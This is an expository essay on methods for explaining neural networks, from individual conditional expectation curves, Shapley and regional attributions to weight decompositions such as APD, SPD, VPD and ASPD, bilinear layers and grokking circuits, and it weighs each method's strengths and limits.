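The most direct remedy is to examine each observation separately. An individual conditional expectation curve, introduced by Goldstein and colleagues, shows how the model's prediction for one observation changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed at that observation's values. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For exclusive-or, two of the four curves rise and two fall, so their average is a flat line that matches none of them.

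If an input doesn't interact with the others, its individual curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. Goldstein and colleagues offer two variants that make differences in shape easier to see. One shifts the curves so that they all start from the same point, and the other plots their slopes, which should coincide if there is no interaction.

They tried these on a random forest that predicts house prices in districts of Boston. Partial dependence on the average age of the homes was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. But the individual curves spread apart, differing at the oldest ages by as much as 14% of the range of prices. Age had hardly any effect below about 60. Above that, it raised the predicted price in some districts and lowered it in others. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested a reason, since predictions rose with age where homes had many rooms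 and fell where they had few.

The method draws one curve per observation, so a thousand observations with a thousand values on each curve require a million model runs. Parts of a curve may also describe impossible cases, because the method changes one input without adjusting the others. Goldstein and colleagues therefore mark each observation's actual value on its curve, so that readers can see how far the curve departs from the data.

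Lek's profile, an older method from ecology, needs only a handful of curves. It varies one input while it holds all the others at their minimum, then at their 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and then at their maximum. This catches exclusive-or, because x₁ has a rising profile with x₂ at its minimum and a falling one with x₂ at its maximum. But the other inputs always move together, which can hide an effect completely. Add a blocking drug b to the earlier example:

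f(x, g, b) = ReLU(x + 10g − 10b − 10)

If x runs from 0 to 10, and g and b have the same distribution between 0 and 1, then g and b are equal at any common percentile and cancel. The sum is then x − 10, and every profile is flat at 0. But for a patient with g = 1 and b = 0, the output is x. A later version of the method holds the other inputs at the centres of clusters in the data, which avoids many unrealistic combinations. Pizarroso and colleagues point out that this also introduces the known weaknesses of clustering.

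### The mean and the spread of the slopes

NeuralSens, software by Pizarroso and colleagues, applies the chain rule to a whole network to calculate the slope for each input at every observation. It then summarizes each input's slopes by their mean, their standard deviation, and the square root of their mean square. The third number combines the first two, since its square is the sum of their squares.

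One demonstration used a network with ten hidden units, trained on data from X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus a little noise, with a third input, X₃, that had no effect. The slopes for X₁ had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2. For X₂ the mean was about −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0, and for X₃ both were close to 0. Judged by the mean alone, X₁, the most important input, would have looked as irrelevant as X₃.

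A large standard deviation in an input's slopes shows that the input's effect varies, but not whether curvature or an interaction is responsible. Pizarroso and colleagues read it as a sign that the input has a nonlinear effect, which is too narrow. In the function x·g, with g either 0 or 1, the effect of x is linear for every patient, but its slope varies between patients because g does. Plotting the slopes can help identify the cause. In a network that predicts Madrid's daily electricity demand, the slope for temperature was negative in winter and positive in summer, which fits the use of heating and air conditioning. Here the temperature itself explains the change of sign.

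These summaries change less when a network is retrained than scores calculated from its weights do. Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks of each size on the simulated data, and once a network had enough hidden units to predict well, the summaries barely changed from one run to the next. That is reassuring, but the function was simple and its three inputs were unrelated, unlike neighboring pixels in a picture.

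### Splitting the function into single inputs, pairs and larger groups

Swingler takes a different approach, for networks whose inputs have only two values, coded as −1 and 1. Any function of n such inputs is a sum with one term for each subset S of the inputs:

f(x) = Σ_S ω_S · Πᵢ∈S xᵢ

The product multiplies the inputs in the subset and is 1 for the empty one. Each coefficient comes from the outputs over all 2ⁿ possible observations:

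ω_S = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ f(x) · Πᵢ∈S xᵢ

This is the Walsh decomposition. (Swingler defines the terms by parity, which reverses some signs.) The coefficients separate what an input does alone from what it does in combination. For the three functions that share the same first layer, recoded to −1 and 1, they are:

| Function | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exclusive-or | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
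| or | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| and | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Exclusive-or depends on its two inputs only in combination, so the coefficient for each input alone is zero. A zero for a single input therefore means either that the input is irrelevant or that it matters only in combination with others, and the coefficients for larger subsets show which. Swingler trained a network to measure how symmetrical a square picture is, and no single pixel had a noticeable coefficient. Every pixel outside the centre column mattered, but only when paired with its mirror image.

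Repeating the decomposition during training shows what kind of function the network computes at each stage. In one experiment, the network learned to count how many inputs were 1, which needs only single-input terms. It first acquired many unnecessary combinations, which disappeared only about 1,000 passes through the data after the error had settled. On the symmetry task, the error dropped sharply when the pair terms became larger than the single-input terms. A second network with the same architecture got stuck while its single-input terms were still larger, and it never learned the task well.

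Swingler's hardest function was a trap function with four inputs. Its output is one less than the number of inputs that are off, except when all of them are on, where the output is 4. Single-input terms fit 15 of the 16 cases perfectly, but the remaining case needs combinations of every size. During training, the single-input terms grew first and the error rose. Those terms then shrank, and the error reached its lowest level only after they had recovered alongside the larger combinations. The error curve alone would have shown the network getting worse and then better, but not why.

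The number of coefficients doubles with each added input, so for 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, Swingler estimated only the single-pixel terms, using 50,000 random inputs. One network relied on few pixels for some digits and classified 89% of the digits correctly. After training with random noise in the pictures, accuracy rose to 93%, but the single-pixel terms reproduced the outputs less closely (a typical error of 0.32 instead of 0.17). Swingler concluded that the more accurate network relied more on combinations of pixels. That is plausible but uncertain, because the typical error also depends on how much the outputs vary. Random pixels also look nothing like digits, so averages over them mostly describe inputs that the network would never receive in use.

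### Two clinical examples

In *Opening the black box of neural networks*, Zhang and colleagues applied several methods to their artificial patients. Garson's score ranked the type of surgery first, followed by lactate (a substance in the blood) and age. For Lek's profile, they trained another network on only the three continuous inputs. The curves for white blood cell count varied widely depending on whether the other two inputs were low or high, so no single score could describe its effect. They also used LIME to explain the predictions for individual patients. For two who survived, being younger than 61 counted towards survival, while the use of drugs that raise blood pressure counted towards death.

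The simulated relationship was a logistic regression, so part of the variation between the curves may come from the probability scale. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 95% probability only to 98%. Overfitting may explain some of the rest. Individual curves and profiles accurately show how a network's output varies, but some of that variation may not occur in patients.

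Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe a much larger example, a warning system for acute kidney injury, in *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained it on 69,081 patients from one Korean hospital and tested it on 72,352 from another, where it had an AUC of 0.84. The system is a recurrent network that reads up to seven days of records in order, not a multilayer perceptron, but the methods that describe it use only its inputs and outputs.

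Two measures of kidney function had the highest average SHAP values. The individual curves were more useful to clinicians because their patterns differed considerably from patient to patient, which the partial dependence plots could not show. The seven-day average also hid that pulse rate, white blood cell count and diuretic use became more important as the moment of prediction approached.

Partial dependence showed no clear effect of haemoglobin or albumin, a blood protein, but accumulated local effects plots showed that both had their greatest effect five to six days before the prediction. This second method divides an input's range into short intervals. For each interval, it uses only the patients whose values lie there and calculates the average change in the prediction between the interval's two ends. It then adds up these averages across the intervals. This avoids most of the impossible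 combinations that partial dependence creates when inputs are correlated. The plots still show averages, so opposite effects in different patients can cancel out.

### Scores for regions

Averaging an input's importance over all observations hides too much of the variation between them, but thousands of separate scores are hard to use. In *Regional Explanations*, Salim Amoukou and Nicolas Brunel propose grouping observations for which the same inputs matter and giving each group its own scores.

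They object to local Shapley values because these aren't fully local. Take six independent inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the function

f = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is at most 0, and X₃ + X₄ otherwise

For an observation with a negative X₆, the output uses only X₁ and X₂. But with all the data as the baseline, the Shapley value of X₁ is ¾ of X₁, and that of X₃ is ¼ of X₃. X₃ gets credit because in half of the orders it switches to its observed value before X₆ does. X₆ then still comes from the baseline, where it is positive half of the time, and the output uses X₃ when X₆ is positive. If X₁ is 0.2 and X₃ is 0.8, their scores are 0.15 and 0.20, so X₃ ranks above X₁ even though the output does not use X₃ for this observation.

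LIME has the same problem in this example. It can also be unstable. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the width of LIME's neighborhood for a random forest trained on German credit data, 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

Their own method works like this:

1. Train a model on all the inputs, and another model without each input in turn.
2. For each observation, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each input.
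3. Group the observations whose lists of losses are similar.
4. Average the lists within each group, and use the result as the explanation for all its members. A new observation joins the nearest group.

They tested it on functions where the inputs in use are known. The table shows what share of those inputs each method ranked at the top. The last column is a single global score based on the same losses.

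| Function | Regional | Shapley | LIME | Global |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two linear pieces, as above | 97% | 41% | 53% | 50% |
| Two curved pieces | 86% | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| Pieces with interactions | 67% | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The 41% figure for Shapley values is puzzling, because the factors of ¾ and ¼ imply that exact Shapley values should place about 80% of the inputs in use at the top for this function. The regional method probably has an advantage here, but a smaller one than the table suggests.

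The method can also miss an interaction as simple as exclusive-or. Consider a function that returns X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. Leaving out either input increases the squared error by the same amount in both cases. Because the lists of losses are identical, the method merges the two groups, even though X₂ has opposite effects in them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the direction of each change to the lists, which separates the groups.

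The experiments on real data about diabetes and Californian house prices used boosted decision trees. Erasing the inputs that the regional scores ranked highest usually damaged the predictions more than erasing the inputs other methods chose. But the method relies on several separately trained models, so its scores describe how useful an input is for predicting the outcome in a region. A particular network may use that input differently.

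### When knowing what is active is enough

If averages hide so much, local scores, which are calculated for a single case, should better predict the effect of an intervention in that case. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a tool to break the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, into 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given sentence. They trained classifiers on these features to recognize positive and negative film reviews, and calculated both SHAP values for each sentence and average SHAP values. Then they switched features off one at a time and measured how the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

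The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes, averaged over 100 sentences, for a classifier with one hidden layer. "Size" ignores the sign of the change and "direction" includes it.

| Features compared | Size: local, global | Direction: local, global |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All candidates | 0.35, −0.22 | 0.10, −0.24 |
| Only those active in the sentence | 0.08, 0.37 | 0.09, −0.44 |

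Switching off a feature that is already zero changes nothing, so local scores benefit from registering which features are zero. This helps them seem far better than the global average at identifying the features with large effects. Among active features, the global average predicted the size of the effect better. With a linear classifier, local scores also lost their advantage in predicting size, but the two scores no longer differed significantly.

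The local scores kept their advantage in direction, as one would expect if averaging mixes opposite effects, but a correlation of 0.09 has little practical use. The SHAP values describe the classifier, whereas the interventions changed the language model, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two systems. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested only one model, one layer and one task.

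### When a global score is the right tool

Some decisions apply to every observation. A hospital that wants to stop paying for a blood test needs to know whether the network ever uses the result, and a separate score for each patient would be a distraction. In the cancelling network, x₂ has no effect at any point between 0 and 1, so any global score based on the network's outputs in that range is 0, and x₂ can be removed.

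An importance score of 0 does not guarantee that the function ignores an input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function on ring-shaped data that depends on an input whose Shapley value is 0 at every point of the ring. This can happen because Shapley values also use combinations of inputs from outside the data, where the function's behavior can exactly offset its dependence on that input on the ring.

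Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values, which spreads the observations over all combinations of the inputs' values. They proved that a small mean absolute score on the shuffled data does justify dropping the input. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, even if it approximates the true Shapley values poorly. The test is cautious, since an input that matters only for impossible combinations of values will stay in the model.

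Whether an input's average score is low enough to drop the input depends on which cases the network would then get wrong. If 2 in 100 patients have the receptor, the dose will get a low average score, and a network without the dose as an input would still predict correctly for the other 98. But it would fail for the two with the receptor, who are the only patients the drug can help.

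## Can better methods read the function from the weights?

Attribution methods mostly alter a network's inputs and record the outputs. Another line of research tries to work out from the weights what a network computes. Most of this research concerns language models, which contain multilayer perceptrons, but the difficulty it starts from can arise in any trained network with many hidden units.

### Features that share hidden units

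The hidden units of the exclusive-or network compute simple functions, but a single hidden unit in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things, such as French text and mentions of dogs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. In this research, a feature is any property of an observation that the network represents, whether or not it is an input.

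Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Let f₁ be 1 if a text is in French, let f₂ be 1 if it mentions a dog, and let both be 0 otherwise. A single value can store both:

h = f₁ − f₂

The next layer can recover the two features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both values are right unless a French text mentions a dog, in which case h is 0 and both features seem to be absent. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 texts. The ReLU values then account for about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear estimate accounts for only 50%. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rare and the next layer is nonlinear.

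A unit can respond to two features without superposition. For example, two units could store French along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and dogs along (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit then responds to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the next layer can separate them perfectly.

When a layer stores more features than it has units, some of the features' directions have to overlap, and the overlap affects the weights. Suppose two units store French along (1, 0) and dogs along (0.6, 0.8), as they might if they also had to store other features. A unit in the next layer is supposed to detect French text. Its weights on the two units are 2 and 0, and its bias is −1.2.

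| French | Dog | Stored values | Weighted sum | Output after bias and ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The effective weight from French to the detector is 2·1 + 0·0 = 2, and from dogs it is 2·0.6 + 0·0.8 = 1.2. The network needs the French connection, but the dogs connection is only interference from the overlap. The bias suppresses this interference when a dog appears alone, but adding a dog to a French text more than doubles the output.

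Another network might store the two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and use weights of 2 and 1.2 because dogs are relevant to its task. The effective weights would be the same. So even someone who knew every feature's direction couldn't tell from the effective weights which connections belong to the computation. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2025 report by Chris Olah and others found this problem in a one-layer language model. For one feature, the useful connections and the interference overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. Olah and his coauthors labelled the report low-confidence.

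Interference has a lower limit. If d features have directions of length 1 in a layer with m units, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For five features in two units, the minimum total is 7.5 over 20 pairs, which gives a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.61. For 40 features in ten units, the minimum root-mean-square overlap is about 0.28.

### Splitting the weights into components

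Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights by what they do, instead of by which unit they belong to. The two-unit layer above shows the difference. Its weights compute

first unit = 1·French + 0.6·dog

second unit = 0·French + 0.8·dog

Splitting these weights by unit gives two components, one for each line, and a text that mentions only a dog needs both. Splitting by feature gives one component that writes (1, 0) when the text is French and another that writes (0.6, 0.8) when it mentions a dog. The components add up to the original weights in both splits, but in the second, a text with only one feature needs only one component.

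In general, the methods write a weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input x with one direction, v, and adds that multiple of another direction, u, to the layer's output. There can be more terms than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which is essential for superposition. Standard techniques such as singular value decomposition find at most two components in a layer that stores five features in two units.

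Many different sums reproduce the same W, so the methods add a further requirement: the network should need as few components as possible for any one observation. The cancelling network, ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂), shows what this can achieve. Neither of its two 10s can be dropped alone. At (0.5, 0.3), dropping the first changes the output from 0.5 to −2.5, and dropping the second changes it to 3.5. But a single component can contain both 10s, reading x₂ and writing (10, 10). Multiplying this component by any m from 0 to 1 gives

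ReLU(x₁ + 10m·x₂) − ReLU(10m·x₂) = x₁

for all inputs between 0 and 1. The component is therefore unnecessary for every such observation. This is the correct verdict on x₂, to which Garson's score gave 95% of the importance.

The components come from the weights, but which of them are needed still depends on the data and can differ between observations. This component would matter if x₁ could be negative.

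### Two methods tested on toy networks

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It starts from random components and trains them towards three goals:

1. All the components must add up to the network's weights.
2. For each observation, the method estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output. It keeps only the k components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own.
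3. A penalty keeps each component simple, so that it reads and writes along few directions in few layers.

They tested APD on networks whose correct components they believed they knew. One type of network compresses its inputs through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. With 40 features in ten units, the components pointed in almost exactly the correct directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 is perfect), but they were about 6% too short. With five features in two units, where the features overlap much more, the components were about 11% too short and training was brittle.

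In a harder test, a network with only 50 hidden units had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one per input. A direct connection supplied the x, so the hidden units had to compute the 100 ReLUs. APD found a component for each function, even though each function used several hidden units and each unit served several functions. Removing half of the components usually changed the output only slightly, as long as the current input needed none of the removed ones. Some components also contained part of a second function, and this was more common in a network with the 50 units spread over two layers.

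APD is expensive because each component is as large as the whole network. It also works only if the user chooses k well, and nobody knows the right k for a real network in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both parts of the method. Their version, SPD, uses rank-one components within single matrices, which take far less memory. Instead of selecting k components, it gives each component c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each observation, and then runs the network with the weights

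W′ = Σ_c m_c · u_c v_cᵀ, with m_c drawn at random between g_c and 1

A component with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random changes and pushes the importances towards 0. (L3D, a related method mentioned in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), reconstructs gradients for individual observations instead of the weights.)

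SPD recovered the directions in the narrow-layer networks correctly to three decimal places, and the lengths to within about 1%. It also decomposed networks that APD couldn't, including one that computed 102 functions with 51 hidden units in three layers. But in the networks with several layers, the results varied with the random starting point.

The two methods disagree about the network with 50 hidden units and 100 functions. Both split the hidden layer's input weights into 100 components, one per function. APD also split the output weights into about 100 components, whereas SPD found a single block that every function uses. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of k. But they had been unsure beforehand which answer was correct, so the "known" answer in this test was partly inferred from the results of the methods being tested.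 SPD also produces roughly one component per function if the penalty on importance is too high, although the output then matches the original less well, which is a warning sign.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the first decomposition of a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a small four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside its layers, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD. It still shrinks unimportant components at random, but it also searches for the combination of changes that damages the output most and trains the components to withstand it.

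The VPD paper uses a deliberately useless decomposition to show why the output must stay correct even when unimportant components are left on. Each observation gets its own made-up component, which gives the right output for that observation and is marked as the only important one. One leftover component makes everything sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces the network perfectly on the data using one component per observation, but it is only a lookup table. VPD rules it out because unimportant components may stay switched on, and the components for other observations would then ruin the output.

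VPD could use up to 38,912 components but used only 9,972, and about 205 at any one position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of its weights. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
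| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The difference in loss is small, but models improve very slowly late in training. An explanation that uses only the important components therefore describes a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. The components also withstand only a weak adversary. The divergence between the altered and the original predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but argue that complete robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can combine tiny effects that hardly ever matter.

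One of their case studies shows how a small explanation can mislead. After an opening angle bracket and the letters "u, v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A search that switched off every unimportant component found a circuit of 14 components that predicted the bracket correctly, but the circuit failed completely when an adversary could leave some of the others on. For a closely related prediction, a search that used the adversary kept 162 components. The researchers also removed the output components of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), which cut the original model's probability to 0.015. With the unimportant components switched off, the same removal left the probability close to 1, as if that layer had no part in the prediction.

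Knowing the components also let the researchers make a targeted edit. In an example they describe as cherry-picked, they changed what one component writes so that the model would complete every text emoticon as a surprised face. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the manual edit. Across the whole dataset, fine-tuning on only ten examples caused more side effects than the manual edit, but it caused fewer in the text around the emoticons.

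### Are the components unique?

A second run of VPD on the same model produces noticeably different components. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component with its closest counterpart from another run, the average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained components and 1 for a perfect match. The directions that the components read and write matched better, at about 0.5 each. Transcoders, an alternative to VPD that uses many more units, each rarely active, to imitate a layer, reached 0.61 to 0.81 with their usual training.

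Symmetries can't explain this, because both runs decomposed the same weights. The researchers suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions. If so, "this component closes brackets" could be true of one decomposition while another equally good one has no such component. The number of components used was much more stable. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across runs in which the number available varied eightfold, while the number that transcoders used grew with their size.

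VPD also doesn't read the function from the weights alone. It decides which components matter at a given position using a second neural network, a transformer that takes the model's hidden values as input. The researchers call one measure of how strongly two attention components interact "static", but even that measure uses data to determine the typical sign of each component's activity.

A decomposition rewrites the sums that go into the hidden units but leaves the activation functions in place, so a component's effect on the output still depends on the activation function's slope at each unit. Nobody could calculate the model's output from Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams, which, as they acknowledge, show how strongly one component influences another for a particular text but not the function that connects them.

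### Tying components to activations

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, treated the dependence on data as an advantage. They argue that a weight matrix allows many decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which parts the model really uses. Their method, ASPD, therefore learns the features in a model's activations and the components of its weights together. Each component has its own feature and is on only when that feature is present:

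output of the matrix ≈ Σ_c g_c · (v_c·x) · u_c, where g_c is 1 if feature c is present and 0 if not

Training compares this sum with the matrix's output, so the signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers, which makes the method practical for larger models. The researchers decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They also separately decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components.

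To test whether a component has a recognizable meaning, the researchers gave a language model four texts that activate the component and one that belongs to another component. The table shows how often the language model picked out the text that didn't belong. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
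| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

VPD is at or near chance on the two larger models, so its success on a four-layer model doesn't seem to carry over. But the developers of a competing method made this comparison, and they decomposed single matrices, whereas VPD's developers decomposed a whole model at once. VPD's developers had found its components about as recognizable as those of ordinary transcoders, once they ignored very small importances.

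In the Qwen model, removing the components most closely linked to a chosen feature changed that feature, relative to other features, 6.7 times as much as removing random components did. With VPD's components, the ratio was 0.9. In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues also recovered parts of a well-studied circuit that predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. Some parts were coarser than expected. For example, one component detects "a word after a name", where they had looked for "a word after John".

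ASPD gains scale by loosening the constraints on its components. Its training objective includes terms for matching the matrix's output and the activations, but none for making the components add up to the original weights. It also leaves out VPD's requirement that components remain removable in any combination, because tests of the extra objectives gave mixed or negative results. The researchers show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, which makes it harder to tell whether ASPD has divided the model's own weights or built a good imitation of what one matrix does on typical data.

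### How can anyone check an explanation?

Someone who claims to have found a part of a network's computation could mean several things. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

1. Some information about it is present in the hidden values.
2. A stated kind of decoder can read its value accurately.
3. The method has found the feature's own direction.
4. Replacing the hidden values with a reconstruction preserves the network's behavior.
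5. Changing the feature changes the behavior by the claimed route.
6. The explanation predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to construct it.

The lookup table of made-up components would pass at level 4 on its own data and fail at level 6. The intruder test isn't on the list because it measures whether people or language models can recognize a pattern, and the network may not use the patterns they recognize. Shi and colleagues describe a control for sparse autoencoders, which split hidden values into rarely active features. Versions whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

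VPD's adversarial test comes closer to level 6 than most tests do, but the model fails it when the search is long enough. Weight decomposition was originally meant to separate useful connections from interference, and whether it does so remains untested. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tried it on a network in which the interference is known.

### Networks with readable weights by design

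Instead of explaining a network after training, researchers can choose an architecture that is easier to read. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums together and has no activation function:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · (aⱼ·x) · (bⱼ·x)

For a single unit with two inputs, the product expands to

(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) = a₁b₁·x₁² + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)·x₁x₂ + a₂b₂·x₂²

Adding up the units only changes the three coefficients. With any number of inputs, the output is exactly a sum of squares and pairwise products, and each coefficient is the total of vⱼ times products of the weights in aⱼ and bⱼ. (An extra input that always equals 1 adds linear terms and a constant.)

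This form suits several of the earlier examples. The drug network's function, x·g, needs a single bilinear unit with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and its one coefficient shows that the effect of the dose is g for every patient. For inputs of 0 or 1, the three functions that shared a first layer become

- exclusive-or: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂
- or: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂
- and: x₁x₂

The coefficient on x₁x₂ now shows how each input changes the effect of the other. The function's values on all inputs determine every coefficient, so multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 changes the weights but not the function or its coefficients.

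Pearce and Dooms argued that activation functions make layers hard to trace, so they built image classifiers and small language models from bilinear layers, which have none. They reported performance competitive with ordinary layers. For a 784-pixel image, each output has 307,720 coefficients, one for each squared pixel and each product of two pixels. Because that is too many to read one by one, they rewrote each output as a weighted sum of squares, Σᵣ λᵣ(eᵣ·x)², and found that a few terms often accounted for most of the effect. The exclusive-or function, written as (x₁ − x₂)², needs only one term.

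Adding a second bilinear layer makes the function hard to read from the weights again. The second layer multiplies sums of pairwise products, which gives products of four inputs, and 784 pixels have about 16 billion of those. Bilinear layers also don't help explain a ReLU network that is already trained.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. Zero is the only weight that can be read with certainty, because nothing passes along that connection. One model had to decide whether a string in a Python program should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and the circuit it used was small enough to follow by hand. One hidden unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes the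 two kinds, and an attention step copies the result to the end of the string. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A hospital with a small network might accept the extra computation, but a company training a leading language model would not.

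### One network explained and one still in dispute

The best-known case of an algorithm recovered from a trained network is older than all of these methods. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, and found that it had learned to do this by adding angles.

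A clock face works the same way. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because turns of 270° and 150° add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. Its middle layers combine the values for a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The score for each possible answer c is then a weighted sum of terms of the form

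cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. With only the slowest frequency, a neighboring answer would score 0.998, so the network uses several frequencies to separate the correct answer from the others more clearly.

Nanda and colleagues could see the frequencies in the weights at both ends of the network, because expressing those weights as waves left only a few large values. For the ReLU layer in the middle, they also examined what the hidden units did on actual inputs. Removing the important frequencies ruined the network's accuracy, while removing the others did not. The task was unusually easy to study because it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could run every one, and because its mathematics gave them a reason to look for waves.

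The task of the network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units is even easier to state. Its hidden layer has about 100,000 weights, and the researchers who designed it had access to all of them. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network relied less on its inputs being mostly zero than superposition would require, but they couldn't determine from their experiments whether this was true. Jai Bhagat and others wrote a follow-up titled *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*.
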